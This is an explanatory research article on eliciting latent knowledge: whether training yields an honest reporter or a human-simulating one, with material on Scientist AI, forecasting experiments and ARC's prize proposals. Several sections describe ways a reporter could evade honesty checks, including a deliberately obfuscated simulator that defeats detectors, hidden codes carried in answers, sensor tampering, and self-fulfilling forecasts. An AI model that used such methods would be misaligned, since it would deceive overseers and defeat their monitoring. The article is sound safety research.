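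Another proposal, *some hacky elk ideas*, uses the held-back sensors only to detect tampering, not to train an honest reporter. If the predicted readings of the two sets of sensors don't match, the system probably predicts that someone will interfere with the sensors. The part of the system that chooses plans has an incentive to fool the ordinary sensors but no direct incentive to fool a person. It might still find a plan that tampers with every sensor, and then the two sets would agree. The check would then fail to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay in the vault from a prediction that it will merely appear to. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to detect that difference.

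### Programs and proofs

Running a program shows what it does on one input. This can expose mistakes that an engineer would miss, so test results can supply correct labels for some disagreement cases. But if a fault appears on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. A system that has detected the fault should answer "no" if asked whether the code is correct, and "almost certainly" if asked whether it will pass the tests. If the test results are the labels, training rewards "almost certainly" for both questions.

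A formal proof covers every input. A proof checker, which is a program that verifies each step, can confirm the proof even if no one can follow the argument. This confirms only that a formal statement follows from the axioms. Someone still has to write that statement, and it may not express what they wanted. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Likewise, a proof that the vault's software never unlocks both doors at once doesn't rule out a thief entering through the ceiling.

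In mathematics, proofs can separate direct reporting from human simulation very well. George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that, up to any limit, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors. The pattern first fails at 906,150,257. A model simulating a mathematician who had checked only the first few million cases would confidently say the conjecture is true, and a computation could show that this answer is wrong.

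It's much less clear that training on such cases would change the system's answers about diamonds. A reporter could answer mathematical questions directly, simulate people on everything else, and fit both sets of labels perfectly. The hope is that reporting the world model on every question is simpler to learn than switching between two methods, but the labels can't establish that.

### What stays out of reach

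No instrument can measure a person's intentions or beliefs, so they can only be inferred. A recording may prove that a jeweler called a fake stone genuine, and a bank statement may prove that the seller paid the jeweler, but the jeweler might still have made an honest mistake.

When causes are contested, by contrast, how the data came about matters more than how reliable each reading is. Suppose the owner hires a guard and installs brighter lights in the same month, and thefts stop. Every record is accurate, but each fits both the explanation that the guard stopped the thefts and the explanation that the lights did. More quiet nights under the same arrangement wouldn't help, which is Bengio's point about observational data that fit several causal models. Switching off the lights on randomly chosen nights might help, because it changes one possible cause without changing the other.

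Measurements can inform a question of value without settling it. A trial can show how much a drug reduces pain and how often it causes nausea, but whether the relief is worth the nausea depends on what people care about. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of a harmful event to people. A system trained on answers to such questions still learns from human judgment, and there may be no other standard for it to learn.

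### Forecasts that events settle

Forecasting gives a system feedback on questions that people can't yet answer. If everyone expects a merger to go through and it collapses, a simulator of those people gets a large penalty. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses this feedback to train a language model on past events. The model receives only news from before a cutoff date and estimates the probability of something that later news settles.

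The researchers started with Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. The 5,120 training questions had cutoff dates from July 2024 to January 2025 and were all about events after the model's knowledge ended. For each question, the model produced four lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability. Training scored these probabilities with the logarithmic score and made the reasoning that led to better scores more likely. The researchers tested the trained model on 500 more questions from the same automated process and on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website.

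| Test questions | Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Qwen3-32B, before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Metaculus | Qwen3-32B, after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Metaculus | Qwen3-235B, no such training | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Automated | Qwen3-32B, before training | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Automated | Qwen3-32B, after training | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Automated | Qwen3-235B, no such training | 0.226 | 0.170 |

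Lower is better in both columns. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Answering 0.5 to every question would give a Brier score of 0.25, so the original model was hardly better than that. Taking the median of seven of its forecasts improved its Metaculus score only to 0.239, so more attempts per question don't explain the gain.

Other groups have found similar gains. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes models trained on 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic questions. An ensemble of seven reached a Brier score of 0.190 and made a 10 percent return in simulated bets on Polymarket, a prediction market. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), an eight-billion-parameter model trained on questions made from news became competitive with much larger models, and its calibration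 also improved on other kinds of questions. However, news outlets can report scientific breakthroughs late, so some of its forecasts were about things that had already happened.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also trained a model's search for evidence. The model trained on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, looking up web pages and financial data from before each cutoff, with a Brier score as the reward. Its calibration improved by 30 to 40 percent, and its searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25. On 265 test questions, it cost about a twentieth as much as Claude Opus 4.5 and scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, against 0.256 for Opus. The difference in score is too small to rank the two models.

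Models scored against real outcomes can still give poorly calibrated answers. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training can drive forecasts toward 0 or 100 percent. One cause may be how GRPO, a popular training method that compares several answers to the same question, scales the answers' scores. According to *AlphaBet* (2026), Bereket and Leskovec showed in 2025 that dividing these scores by their spread can cause overconfidence about chance events.

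Suppose an event has a 90 percent chance of happening, and the model answers 0.89 once and 0.91 once. If the event happens, the higher answer's logarithmic score is better by 0.022. If it doesn't, the higher answer's score is worse by 0.201. The loss is nine times as large as the gain and happens one-ninth as often, so on average training favors neither answer. Dividing by the spread of the scores makes the gain and the loss the same size. Training then raises the model's answer nine times for every time it lowers it, and the answer drifts toward certainty. The version that Turtel and colleagues used subtracts the group's average score without dividing by the spread.

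These results are only partly relevant to human-simulator answers. They show that outcomes can move a model away from its earlier, badly calibrated guesses, which presumably owed a lot to human text. None of the experiments tested whether the stated probability matched what the model represented internally. A model could also improve by learning how often newsworthy events happen, without getting any better at reporting what it knows about a particular case.

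The outcomes also depended partly on judgment. In *Future-as-Label*, another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, read the later news and decided what had happened, and the researchers dropped questions that it couldn't settle with high confidence. They argue that its errors add only noise because it never sees the forecasts. Hiding the forecasts does prevent the forecaster from influencing its grader, but the errors can still follow a pattern. Suppose the question is whether a theft will occur at the vault this month, and reporters learn of only 30 percent of thefts behind fake screens before the question closes. On the night in our example, the direct answer is 0.51, but the probability that the news will support "yes" is 0.51 × 0.3, or about 0.15, and training on news would favor that lower number. Outcomes help only with disagreement cases that are eventually discovered.

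### True, false or unknown

No signal covers every question, so it matters what a system does beyond its training data. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argues that one kind of predictor would fail safely. It labels a statement "true" if the statement's probability is close enough to 1, "false" if it is close enough to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. The predictor is trained on statements whose truth is certain, such as proven theorems.

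Such a classifier might learn to recognize only what people could establish with their present methods, or it might also find deductions that no human algorithm would reach. *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (Bengio, 2025) describes human scientific facts as a set inside the larger set of all true facts. The classifier could learn the smaller set or any set between the two. In the worst case it would answer "unknown" when it had the answer, which is why Bengio thinks people can trust its confident answers. A cautious operator would refuse any action whose safety was unknown, so withheld answers would make the system less useful but not less safe.

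This asymmetry would be valuable, but it depends on the classifier accepting only true statements. The classifier could instead learn the set of statements that a careful expert *would accept* as established. That set also contains all the training examples, so correct examples wouldn't rule it out. It also includes false statements, such as Pólya's conjecture, for an expert who has seen only the supporting cases, and "the diamond is in the vault" on the night of the fake screen. A classifier that learned this set would give confident false answers. Bengio's worst case is a system that holds back knowledge that people lack, but a human simulator also repeats people's mistakes.

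One commenter on *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, a forum discussion of his earlier 2024 plan, wrote that the idea doesn't avoid the problem of eliciting latent knowledge and has to address it directly.

### What the proof establishes

The 2026 paper has a formal version. Let *Q* be the predictor's probability and *Pₙ* the posterior after *n* records. For a tolerance *ρ* between 0 and 1, an answer about statement *y* in context *x* is a failure of epistemic caution if

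$$Q(y\mid x)>1-\tfrac{\rho}{2}\ \text{ while }\ P_n(y\mid x)<1-\rho,$$

or, at the other end, if *Q* is below *ρ*/2 while *Pₙ* is above *ρ*. With *ρ* = 0.1, this gives the thresholds of 0.95 and 0.90 from before. Proposition 4.14 is the result, mentioned earlier, that the share of such failures among deployment questions goes to zero with training.

The proof first shows that *Q* and *Pₙ* differ by more than *ρ*/2 in any failure. It then uses Assumption 4.13, which is that *Q* converges to *Pₙ* on deployment questions. This means that the share of questions on which they differ by more than a margin *δₜ* goes to zero with training, as does *δₜ* itself. Once *δₜ* is below *ρ*/2, every failure is among those questions, so the share of failures also goes to zero. The proof is correct, but it adds little to what the assumption already states.

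If the posterior for the diamond is 0.49, the assumption already excludes the human simulator, because its answer of 0.98 misses by 0.49 and convergence requires such misses to become vanishingly rare. The proposition therefore can't be used to argue that training will avoid human-simulator answers, since it assumes that training has already avoided them.

Any reason to believe the premise has to come from the training objective. Bengio and colleagues require an objective whose only minimum is the posterior, on every question in a specified family. Training on human labels doesn't meet this requirement, because the direct reporter and the human simulator can score equally well. An objective that met it would break the tie, and they cite early work on using neural networks to approximate posteriors over causal structures. But this is a requirement for a future design. The objective would have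 to score answers about unobserved diamonds, for which there are no labels, and training would have to come close to the minimum on those questions too.

Even then, the guarantee only limits the share of questions the predictor gets wrong. If one deployment question in a thousand concerned a night with a fake screen, a predictor that matched the posterior on the other 999 and simulated the owner on that one would have a failure rate of only 0.1 percent. Convergence would remove that failure in the limit, but real training is finite, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor with finite training may be overconfident on rare questions. The failure rate also depends on who is asking. An agent that submits a million plans for approval can find ten bad ones that pass, even if the predictor wrongly approves only one in 100,000. The assumption does cover whatever questions the deployment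 process selects, but this makes it a stronger assumption than one about ordinary users' questions.

As before, the assumption excludes nothing if "diamond present" has come to mean "the owner would say so" and the posterior itself is 0.98.

### Asking about the probability

The three-way classifier is meant for statements that are definitely true or false given the data. Most questions about danger aren't like that. Even a perfect reasoner might be unsure whether the diamond is in the vault. Bengio's solution is to ask about the posterior, for example "is the posterior probability that the diamond is present between 0.4 and 0.6?" The prior, the data and the rules of probability determine the answer, so it is a mathematical truth even though nobody has looked in the vault. The same method works for questions about a jeweler's intentions, which nobody can observe.

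Claim 4.18 adds a margin for error. If the predictor is within *δ* of the posterior with high probability, then for an interval from *l* to *h*,

$$l+\delta<Q(y\mid x)<h-\delta\quad\text{implies}\quad l<P_n(y\mid x)<h$$

with the same high probability. With a *δ* of 0.03, an answer of 0.49 establishes that the posterior is between 0.4 and 0.6. An answer of 0.58 is too close to the edge to decide. An owner who wants a guard whenever the probability is below 0.9 can act on either answer.

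A question can have a definite answer that nobody can compute. A few lines of code can calculate the exact posterior for the three-state vault, so developers could train on small problems like this without human judgments. Nobody can check a posterior over theories of the whole world this way. A reporter trained on the small problems might learn to approximate the posterior, or it might learn to predict what a competent statistician would calculate from the evidence people know about. On the night of the fake screen, the statistician wouldn't know about the floor sensor and would put the probability between 0.95 and 1.

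### When a forecast changes its own outcome

Learning from outcomes becomes dangerous if the system's answers help to cause them. Suppose a bank has a 30 percent chance of failing this month. A forecast of 0.3 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21. But if depositors trust the system enough, publishing a forecast of 0.99 would start a run that raises the chance of failure to 99 percent, and the expected penalty would be about 0.01. Training on the results of published forecasts would therefore reward the system for causing the bank to fail, even though the scoring rule is strictly proper.

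Under Scientist AI's training rules, the objective, the updates and the choice between saved versions of the predictor must not depend on the consequences of deploying its answers. Bengio adds that training must also exclude anticipated effects, since a system could model how a biased answer would reduce its future errors. The predictor may still answer questions about the effects of publishing a forecast. In the bank example, forecasts of 0.30 and 0.99 would each be accurate if published. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between them to separate code with explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the less harmful answer.

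The forecasting experiments mostly avoid the conflict, because they use events that were over before training began. A forecast made during training about a 2024 election can't change who won. Looking up old web pages doesn't change the result either, but rewarding a model for its choice of searches trains it to act, and Scientist AI would leave acting to separate components. The conflict would become direct if developers let a deployed forecaster learn continuously from the events it had forecast. Turtel and colleagues write that such feedback loops are "under active exploration".

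Scientist AI could use some of the same information later. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add observed consequences to a larger dataset as ordinary records and train a new predictor on it. That predictor would have to account for the bank's failure, including the earlier forecast's role in it, but would get no reward for having made that forecast come true.

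## Is the human simulator easier to learn?

Measurements and outcomes can provide correct labels for some questions that people would get wrong. But when the direct reporter and the human simulator match the labels equally well, which one training produces depends on factors other than the labels, or in Bayesian terms, on the prior.

### Length and fit

Let *L(D)* and *L(S)* be the number of bits needed to write the direct reporter and the human simulator as programs, given that the world model already exists. If a program of *L* bits has a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, Bayes' rule gives

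$$\log_2\frac{P(D\mid\text{data})}{P(S\mid\text{data})}=\big[L(S)-L(D)\big]+\big[\log_2P(\text{data}\mid D)-\log_2P(\text{data}\mid S)\big]$$

The first bracket is the difference in length and the second is the difference in fit. A positive total favors the direct reporter, and each additional bit doubles the odds.

Suppose the direct reporter is 500 bits shorter than the simulator. In the earlier example, 100 predictable errors among 10,000 labels reduce its fit by 663 bits. The simulator is therefore ahead by 163 bits, which makes the odds about 10⁴⁹ to 1 in its favor. Each error reduces the direct reporter's fit by about 6.6 bits, so a 500-bit advantage in length makes up for 75 errors.

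| Predictable errors | Bits lost in fit | Total, with a 500-bit advantage in length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +500 |
| 50 | 331 | +169 |
| 75 | 497 | +3 |
| 100 | 663 | −163 |

If there are no errors, the odds depend only on the difference in length. Even a ten-bit difference gives odds of 1,024 to 1, and further correct labels from ordinary nights would not change them.

The formula also applies to mixtures. Suppose it takes 100 bits to add an exception to the direct reporter, so that it answers "present" on nights with a fake screen. This hybrid fits the labels as well as the simulator does and is still 400 bits shorter, so it beats both pure reporters. The owner would get honest answers about everything except fake screens.

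Real training doesn't measure a solution's length in bits, but gradient descent tends to find solutions near its starting point. Developers can also add a mild preference for simplicity by shrinking the weights or stopping training early. The formula is a simplified model of such preferences, and the lengths here are only illustrative.

### Reading a belief or modeling a person

There is a natural argument that the direct reporter should be shorter. A system that correctly predicts that a screen will show a picture of the diamond must already represent the screen somehow. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that the easiest way to answer questions would be to translate this understanding into words. The direct reporter needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the system's model, whereas a simulator built from scratch needs the person's entire model of the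 world and a method of reasoning with it. Developers could increase this difference by training a reporter for a single question. The direct reporter would then need only the concept of a diamond in a vault, but the simulator would still need most of the person's model and reasoning.

The simulator's length depends on the person's model of the world, while the direct reporter's length can grow with the system's model. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking a system how many people are in a room. The rule for finding the answer is simple if the system models the world as solid bodies, more complex if it models molecules, and more complex still if it models atoms or fields. If a simulator takes 50,000 bits, a direct reporter might take 100 bits when the system's model contains objects, and more than 50,000 when the model's parts match nothing people have names for. They acknowledge that the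 physics example isn't realistic, and the physical world has only finite complexity. They worry more about "messy" mismatches, in which much of a network's internal computation doesn't correspond to any concept a person would recognize.

The simulator is even shorter when the world model already includes people, which is the case that first worried Christiano. He noted in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* that honest answering may then be the only option that needs new machinery. In one of his illustrations, the world model takes a trillion bits, honest answering takes another 10,000, and predicting the human's answers takes only another 1,000, because the simulator just has to point to the part of the model that represents what people write in the training set. At 6.6 bits per label, overcoming that 9,000-bit difference would take about 1,360 correctly labeled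 cases where the honest and simulated answers differ.

One reader of the 2021 report objected that the simulator should grow with the system, because if labelers get help from AI assistants that improve as the system does, the simulator has to represent everything those labelers now understand. The reply was that there may be an upper limit on the complexity of what people can work out, even with help. The assistants may also share most of their weights with the system, so describing them takes few extra bits. Computation time seemed a more promising source of difficulty for the simulator, since developers can use far more computation to label one example than the system uses to answer it.

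### Charging for computation

Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers training that depends only on a system's behavior. Most of the proposals that follow also use information about how the reporter gets its answers, or about what else those answers can be used for.

One option is to penalize computation time. The simulator has to reason through the person's whole model to answer even one question, while the direct reporter can look up the answer in work the predictor has already done. But if the predictor is a Bayes net with ten trillion nodes, looking up an answer may mean visiting a very large number of them. If reasoning in the person's model takes a fixed amount of time, the simulator will be faster than the direct reporter once the predictor is large enough.

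That reasoning may not take a fixed amount of time, because working out what happened from a video can be arbitrarily hard. If 60 yes-or-no facts are unknown and only one combination fits the video, checking every combination takes 2⁶⁰ steps, or about a billion billion. The predictor may have to solve such a puzzle anyway to predict the rest of the video, and the direct reporter can reuse the solution. To reuse it, the human simulator would first have to translate it into human concepts, which is what the direct reporter does.

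The advantage appears only if training includes puzzles that the predictor has solved, that the simulator can't solve without a lot of computation, and whose answers the labeler knows, perhaps because the labeler staged the scene. An encrypted message, for example, is no use if the predictor can't decode it either. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a clever dataset that meets these conditions, and they found this approach much more hopeful than the ones they had considered before.

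A variation also penalizes the reporter for the computation the predictor does to produce whatever the reporter reads. For example, a thief might put up a screen at 1 a.m. and take the diamond at 2, and the screen might rip at 5. If the predictor works through the night in order, the direct reporter can answer once the prediction reaches 2 a.m., but the simulator needs the prediction for 5 a.m. to determine whether the owner will notice. The reporter's own computation must also be penalized, since it could otherwise read the raw inputs and repeat the predictor's work without penalty.

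This fails if the owner's belief is settled before the facts are. Suppose the thief disables the camera at 1 a.m., leaving no clue the owner will ever find, and only later decides whether to take the diamond. A reporter could save time by answering "present" as soon as the prediction establishes either that the diamond will stay or that the owner will think so. If that shortcut ever saves time on the training questions, training may favor it, and the reporter will then answer "present" even if this thief takes the diamond.

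In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Its *ELK prize results* describes several entries that restricted which parts of the predictor the reporter could read. Fixing a small set of parts in advance doesn't work if the predictor keeps something like a list of sentences, because a given fact could be stored anywhere in it. Showing the reporter a random selection might produce some honest reporters, but not if every selection that is enough for an honest answer is also enough to simulate the person.

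### Checking answers against one another

A human simulator gives the most convincing answer to each question separately, and these answers may be implausible together. Suppose the vault system sometimes runs an odd sequence of memory operations that freezes the camera picture. Each time this happens, a burglar enters and the video still shows the diamond. The human simulator explains each case as the owner would, by saying that the burglar gave up. If the owner thinks burglars give up one time in ten, a single case is unremarkable, but twelve in a row have a probability of one in a trillion. A person who compared the answers would suspect that the reporter was reasoning from a different model than the predictor.

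Developers could penalize suspicious patterns in a reporter's answers across many inputs. Christiano and colleagues reply that a reporter might produce a consistent set of false answers, for instance that the memory operations set off an alarm that scares burglars away. Finding these answers might take perhaps only a little computation. If the person's model has *N* nodes and the predictor has 10¹²*N*, an intermediate model with 2*N* nodes might be enough to find the patterns that need explaining. A thousand runs of the intermediate model would involve 2,000*N* nodes in total, far fewer than the predictor has.

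In a later exchange, a reader questioned why a model only twice as large as the person's would reveal most of the patterns that one a trillion times larger would. The reply was that the most suspicious patterns come from the largest differences between human and AI judgments, and that a slightly better model would probably reveal those first. That seems plausible for the memory operations, which a good engineer might understand, but less so for an attack based on unknown physics. Christiano and colleagues described their argument as "very far from watertight".

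Another prize entry required the reporter's answers to change gradually when the world does. Suppose a thief puts up the screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct reporter's answers would hardly change from one attempt to the next. The simulator would answer that the diamond was gone until the screen went up too fast for the camera, then abruptly switch to answering that it was present. But it is hard to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor represents the world in sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its internal state but greatly changes what that state represents, so an honest translation would also change abruptly.

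### Making honest answers useful

The simulator's answers carry less information about the world because they are the same whether or not the diamond is behind the screen. Rewarding varied answers doesn't help, since a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video. A better test is whether the answers help another AI system with a task, such as reconstructing the predictor's state or predicting what the sensors will show next.

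The two systems could pass this test by developing a code. Suppose the reporter answers 20 yes-or-no questions that no labeler can check. If the other system could already guess each honest answer with 99 percent confidence, each honest answer carries only about 0.08 bits of information, or 1.6 bits for all 20. If the reporter instead uses the answers as a code, they can carry 20 bits. Small changes in wording could carry still more.

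Limiting the reporter to short answers and checking them for consistency makes such codes harder to use. But the Alignment Research Center points out that the reporter could still encode information by choosing among plausible worlds that differ in details the evidence doesn't settle. An extreme example of such a detail is what is happening on the far side of the moon. Developers could leave out irrelevant questions like that, but when tampering is possible, the evidence may not settle even whether someone has tampered with the camera. The center awarded prizes to proposals that failed only in this more complicated way, because it wasn't clear that a reporter could always use such a code efficiently.

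In one prize-winning entry, the predictor could predict the rest of the video only by asking the reporter questions in ordinary language. A reporter that simulated a human would discard information the predictor needed, so more accurate predictions would require more honest answers. The entry listed weaknesses including hidden codes and a reporter that passes along the original input when asked for it. It proposed penalties for long, unpredictable or unnatural answers, which would interfere with simple codes but not with every possible code. The limited communication between the reporter and the predictor might also make the predictor worse at its main task.

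Another design lets the predictor use a person's reasoning as a tool. Partway through a prediction, the system translates its state into beliefs for a fixed model of a human mind, lets that model reason for a while, and translates the result back. If the system first had to simulate the person to fill in those beliefs, it would gain nothing from the extra reasoning. An honest translation gives the human model something useful to work on. Training would vary when the system does this, so that the translator couldn't tell whether its translation would be used for the prediction or for a report.

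A system could also get useful work out of the human model without translating honestly. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, suggested that the system could give it pictures from imaginary extra cameras. These would be accurate and helpful during training, but a clever enough theft could fool the imaginary cameras as well. The Alignment Research Center describes a stranger possibility, in which the system invents a scene containing a computer whose output matters to the story. The human model then works out what the computer will print, which is a calculation the predictor needs. The design's author thought it 90 percent likely that no simple version would avoid every such counterexample.

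### A simulator in disguise

Developers might try to detect directly whether a reporter contains a model of a person. They could train another system to predict human behavior from the reporter's internal activity, or measure how much they would have to change the reporter to make it predict people well. Training would then penalize reporters that appear to contain such a model.

The Alignment Research Center responds with a *deliberately obfuscated human simulator*. Obfuscating a program makes its workings very hard to recover without changing its behavior. Many cryptographers think a very strong form is possible, in which no efficient observer could learn anything from the rewritten code beyond what it does. An obfuscated simulator would still give the owner's answers, but its internal activity would not help predict the owner's other behavior. With the lengths from Christiano's illustration,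 a 1,000-bit simulator plus 2,000 bits of scrambling would still be 7,000 bits shorter than the direct reporter.

The same trick defeats a penalty that Christiano and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A direct reporter translates the internals of one particular predictor. If it finds the diamond by comparing the 38th and 187th nodes, it will give nonsense when attached to a predictor whose nodes are arranged differently. A simulator needs only the video, so it works with many predictors, and training could penalize reporters that do. But a simulator could include a check that makes it give nonsense whenever the predictor isn't the expected one. The check adds few bits if the predictor has a short description, as a model of physics with simple laws and trillions of atoms might. Two prize entries extended the penalty to reporters that could easily be adapted to other predictors, but obfuscating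 the simulator would make it difficult to adapt.

Ordinary training does not reward scrambling a human simulator, since scrambling only makes the program longer. The counterexample matters when developers train against a detector, because they then reward whatever the detector misses. Even then, it shows only that a scrambled simulator could exist and score well, and gradient descent might never find one.

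### Getting the cost of honesty back

Christiano's 2021 proposal is meant to offset any extra bits that honest answering takes by saving the same number elsewhere. The model has two output parts, or *heads*, one that answers honestly and one that predicts what a human would say. The learning procedure first chooses both heads and the half of the world model that doesn't cover how people answer questions. It then fills in the rest on the condition that the heads agree on a set of reliable questions.

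With a world model of *N* bits, the first stage costs *N*/2 + 11,000 bits. The second would normally cost another *N*/2. But most random descriptions of human behavior wouldn't have people using words in the way the honest head does. If only one in 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ would, the condition already supplies 10,000 bits of information about people, and the total is

$$\left(\tfrac{N}{2}+11{,}000\right)+\left(\tfrac{N}{2}-10{,}000\right)=N+1{,}000$$

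This is the same as the complexity of the human simulator alone. At best the proposal produces a tie, so Christiano added a second step to break it, in which a more careful labeling process corrects some of the simpler process's mistakes.

In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), Hubinger compares two programs that share a world model and a method of deduction. The first translates the question into its internal language and translates the conclusion back. The second treats the question as a string of characters and looks up what a human would say. The second program doesn't have to interpret the question, so it may be shorter.

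Hubinger first asks whether the proposal is needed. He thinks it very plausible that the two programs would already be about equally long under an ordinary preference for simplicity, because a world model that includes people must contain a lot of information about their language, which the honest program could reuse. This wouldn't work if the world model represented people only as networks of neurons, since the meanings of words would be hard to read from those. It would also fail if the model represented human reasoning together with its biases, because the simplest way to reuse that reasoning would copy its mistakes.

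He then looks for programs that exploit the agreement condition. The condition is powerful because a program can impose any requirement on the training data using only the bits needed to state it. One competing program requires part of each input to predict the rest. This determines much of the world model, probably including natural language, so also requiring honest agreement would save few additional bits.

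Applying the condition to every possible input, rather than only the training data, should mostly prevent this. But nobody can answer every possible question, so the heads should have to agree only on questions the human ought to understand. A program can then satisfy the condition by modeling a human who understands nothing, which Hubinger calls the "rocks for brains" problem. The condition saved bits because the heads were unlikely to agree by chance, and it no longer does so if such a human satisfies it automatically.

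Another loophole is to describe people who never get into complicated situations. If nobody ever chooses to live for a million years, for example, the description doesn't need to cover what such a person would say. Hubinger found a modification that doubles the complexity of this kind of shortcut, but that may not be enough. He considered the training-data problem and the rocks-for-brains problem essentially fatal to the versions they affect. He thought developers might solve the rocks-for-brains problem, though, by requiring agreement only on basic facts that they could define without referring to a human's understanding.

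In a 2022 post on anomaly detection, the Alignment Research Center later proposed an approach that doesn't require the direct reporter to be simpler. The idea is to find an explanation for why the predictor normally expects the camera to show the diamond, then check whether it still applies on a new night. If a thief swapped the diamond for an exact replica, the picture would be the same, but the usual explanation, that the atoms stayed where they were, would no longer apply. The center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identifies finding such explanations as the likely main technical risk.

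Anomaly detection is now "mostly on the back burner", according to Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview that gives one researcher's personal view. The overview puts more emphasis on understanding why networks perform well. It also recommends monitoring structures as training adds them to the network, because they may be impossible to recover after training if the weights are obfuscated.

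### What the worst case says about ordinary training

Christiano and colleagues develop these arguments as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible world in which it fails. That world has to be consistent but doesn't have to be likely.

Most of the counterexamples therefore assume that simulating a person is much shorter and faster than translating honestly, then show that a proposed penalty wouldn't reverse the difference. Some need further assumptions, such as the use of unsettled details to carry a code, which Alignment Research Center calls "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world". If honest translation takes only a few bits in a real network, these counterexamples give no reason to expect a simulator.

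Neither the argument from predictable errors nor the tie on correct labels depends on a worst case. The worst-case arguments also show that penalizing complexity or computation time doesn't guarantee that training will favor the intended model over the human simulator when the two tie.

Fine-tuning usually starts from a pretrained language model, which has probably learned both many facts and what different kinds of people would say about them. Either reporter might then need only a short addition to the model. A small difference in the length of these additions, or a few dozen predictable labeling errors, could decide which reporter training produces. Careful labeling is therefore more valuable than a worst-case analysis would suggest, because a modest error rate can outweigh a modest bias toward the honest reporter.

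Training order may matter too. Many machine-learning researchers expect a system that becomes honest early, while its model is still simple, to stay honest because each later step requires only a small update. A group of prize entries proposed a method based on this idea, which trains a series of reporters for increasingly capable predictors. The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor may develop a second way of representing the world alongside the first. In the Game of Life, it might first track individual cells and later also track gliders, which are patterns that move across the grid. The reporter would need an addition to handle the second representation, and a human simulator might be shorter than a new translation. The reporter could end up answering honestly about whatever the predictor represents in the old way and simulating people about the rest.

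Such mixtures seem more likely in practice than a pure version of either reporter. They would also be hard to notice, because a reporter could pass many honesty tests on familiar subjects and still simulate people on the newest and least understood ones. Christiano and colleagues were fairly optimistic in 2021. They had several methods that seemed to handle the simplest counterexample, and it was no longer clear to them that the difficulty was fundamental rather than a series of technical problems.

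### A prior over causal models

In the 2025 Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues make the preference for short descriptions explicit. They weigh theories by length and fit, the same two quantities used in the odds formula.

The direct reporter fits the data better when the owner's wrong entries are recorded as communication acts, because it then doesn't lose the 663 bits. It may even gain some bits if Bengio and colleagues are right that one latent fact often explains statements from many sources.

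The effect on length is less clear. To predict both the floor sensor and the owner's log, a good theory needs one variable for the diamond and another for the owner's opinion. Switching the name "the diamond is in the vault" from one variable to the other leaves the causal structure and nearly all of the description unchanged. A preference for short causal models therefore favors including both variables, but hardly affects which of them a question about the diamond refers to.

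Whether the human simulator is easier to learn depends on the length of the rule that connects sentences to variables. The honest rule connects each sentence to the fact it describes, which requires knowing what sentences mean. The human simulator's rule only needs the string of words and a model of people, because it connects each sentence to whether people would assert it. Hubinger makes much the same comparison, and a similar answer applies here. The honest rule may be short if the model already represents how people connect words to things and can use this knowledge without copying their mistakes.

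The choice of programming language for writing down theories also matters, and Bengio and colleagues call it an important question. A theory that is 1,000 bits longer in one language than in another can usually make up the difference by predicting better as data accumulate. But when two rules make the same predictions on the data, more data can't offset a preference that comes from the language, so the preference is permanent. Designers could choose a language in which the direct rule is short, but to do that reliably for unfamiliar concepts, they would already need to know much of the translation.

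The formal prior may also differ from the one that operates in practice, because the neural networks that approximate the posterior learn some things more quickly or easily than others. A 500-bit advantage for the direct reading in the formal prior would help only if the trained network reproduced it.

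## What have experiments with language models found?

Since 2023, researchers have partly tested whether training favors the direct reporter or the human simulator, nearly always using neural language models. No published experiment appears to have tested a question-answering system built on an explicit Bayesian world model, so the results apply to Scientist AI only indirectly, mainly through LawZero's idea of continuing to train an existing language model.

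Ordinary accuracy tests do little to distinguish a human simulator from a direct reporter. If people judge 980 of a benchmark's 1,000 true-or-false questions correctly, a perfect human simulator would score 98 percent, and only the other 20 questions could reveal the difference. Researchers therefore need many cases where the two would disagree, and they need to know the right answers. To get these, they usually replace the uninformed human with a stand-in whose mistakes they can identify, such as a much smaller model or a made-up character.

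### Strong students with weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the human's place. They fine-tuned it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. The main measure was

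$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

where the ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 90 percent, a student that is right 75 percent of the time has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would recover none of it.

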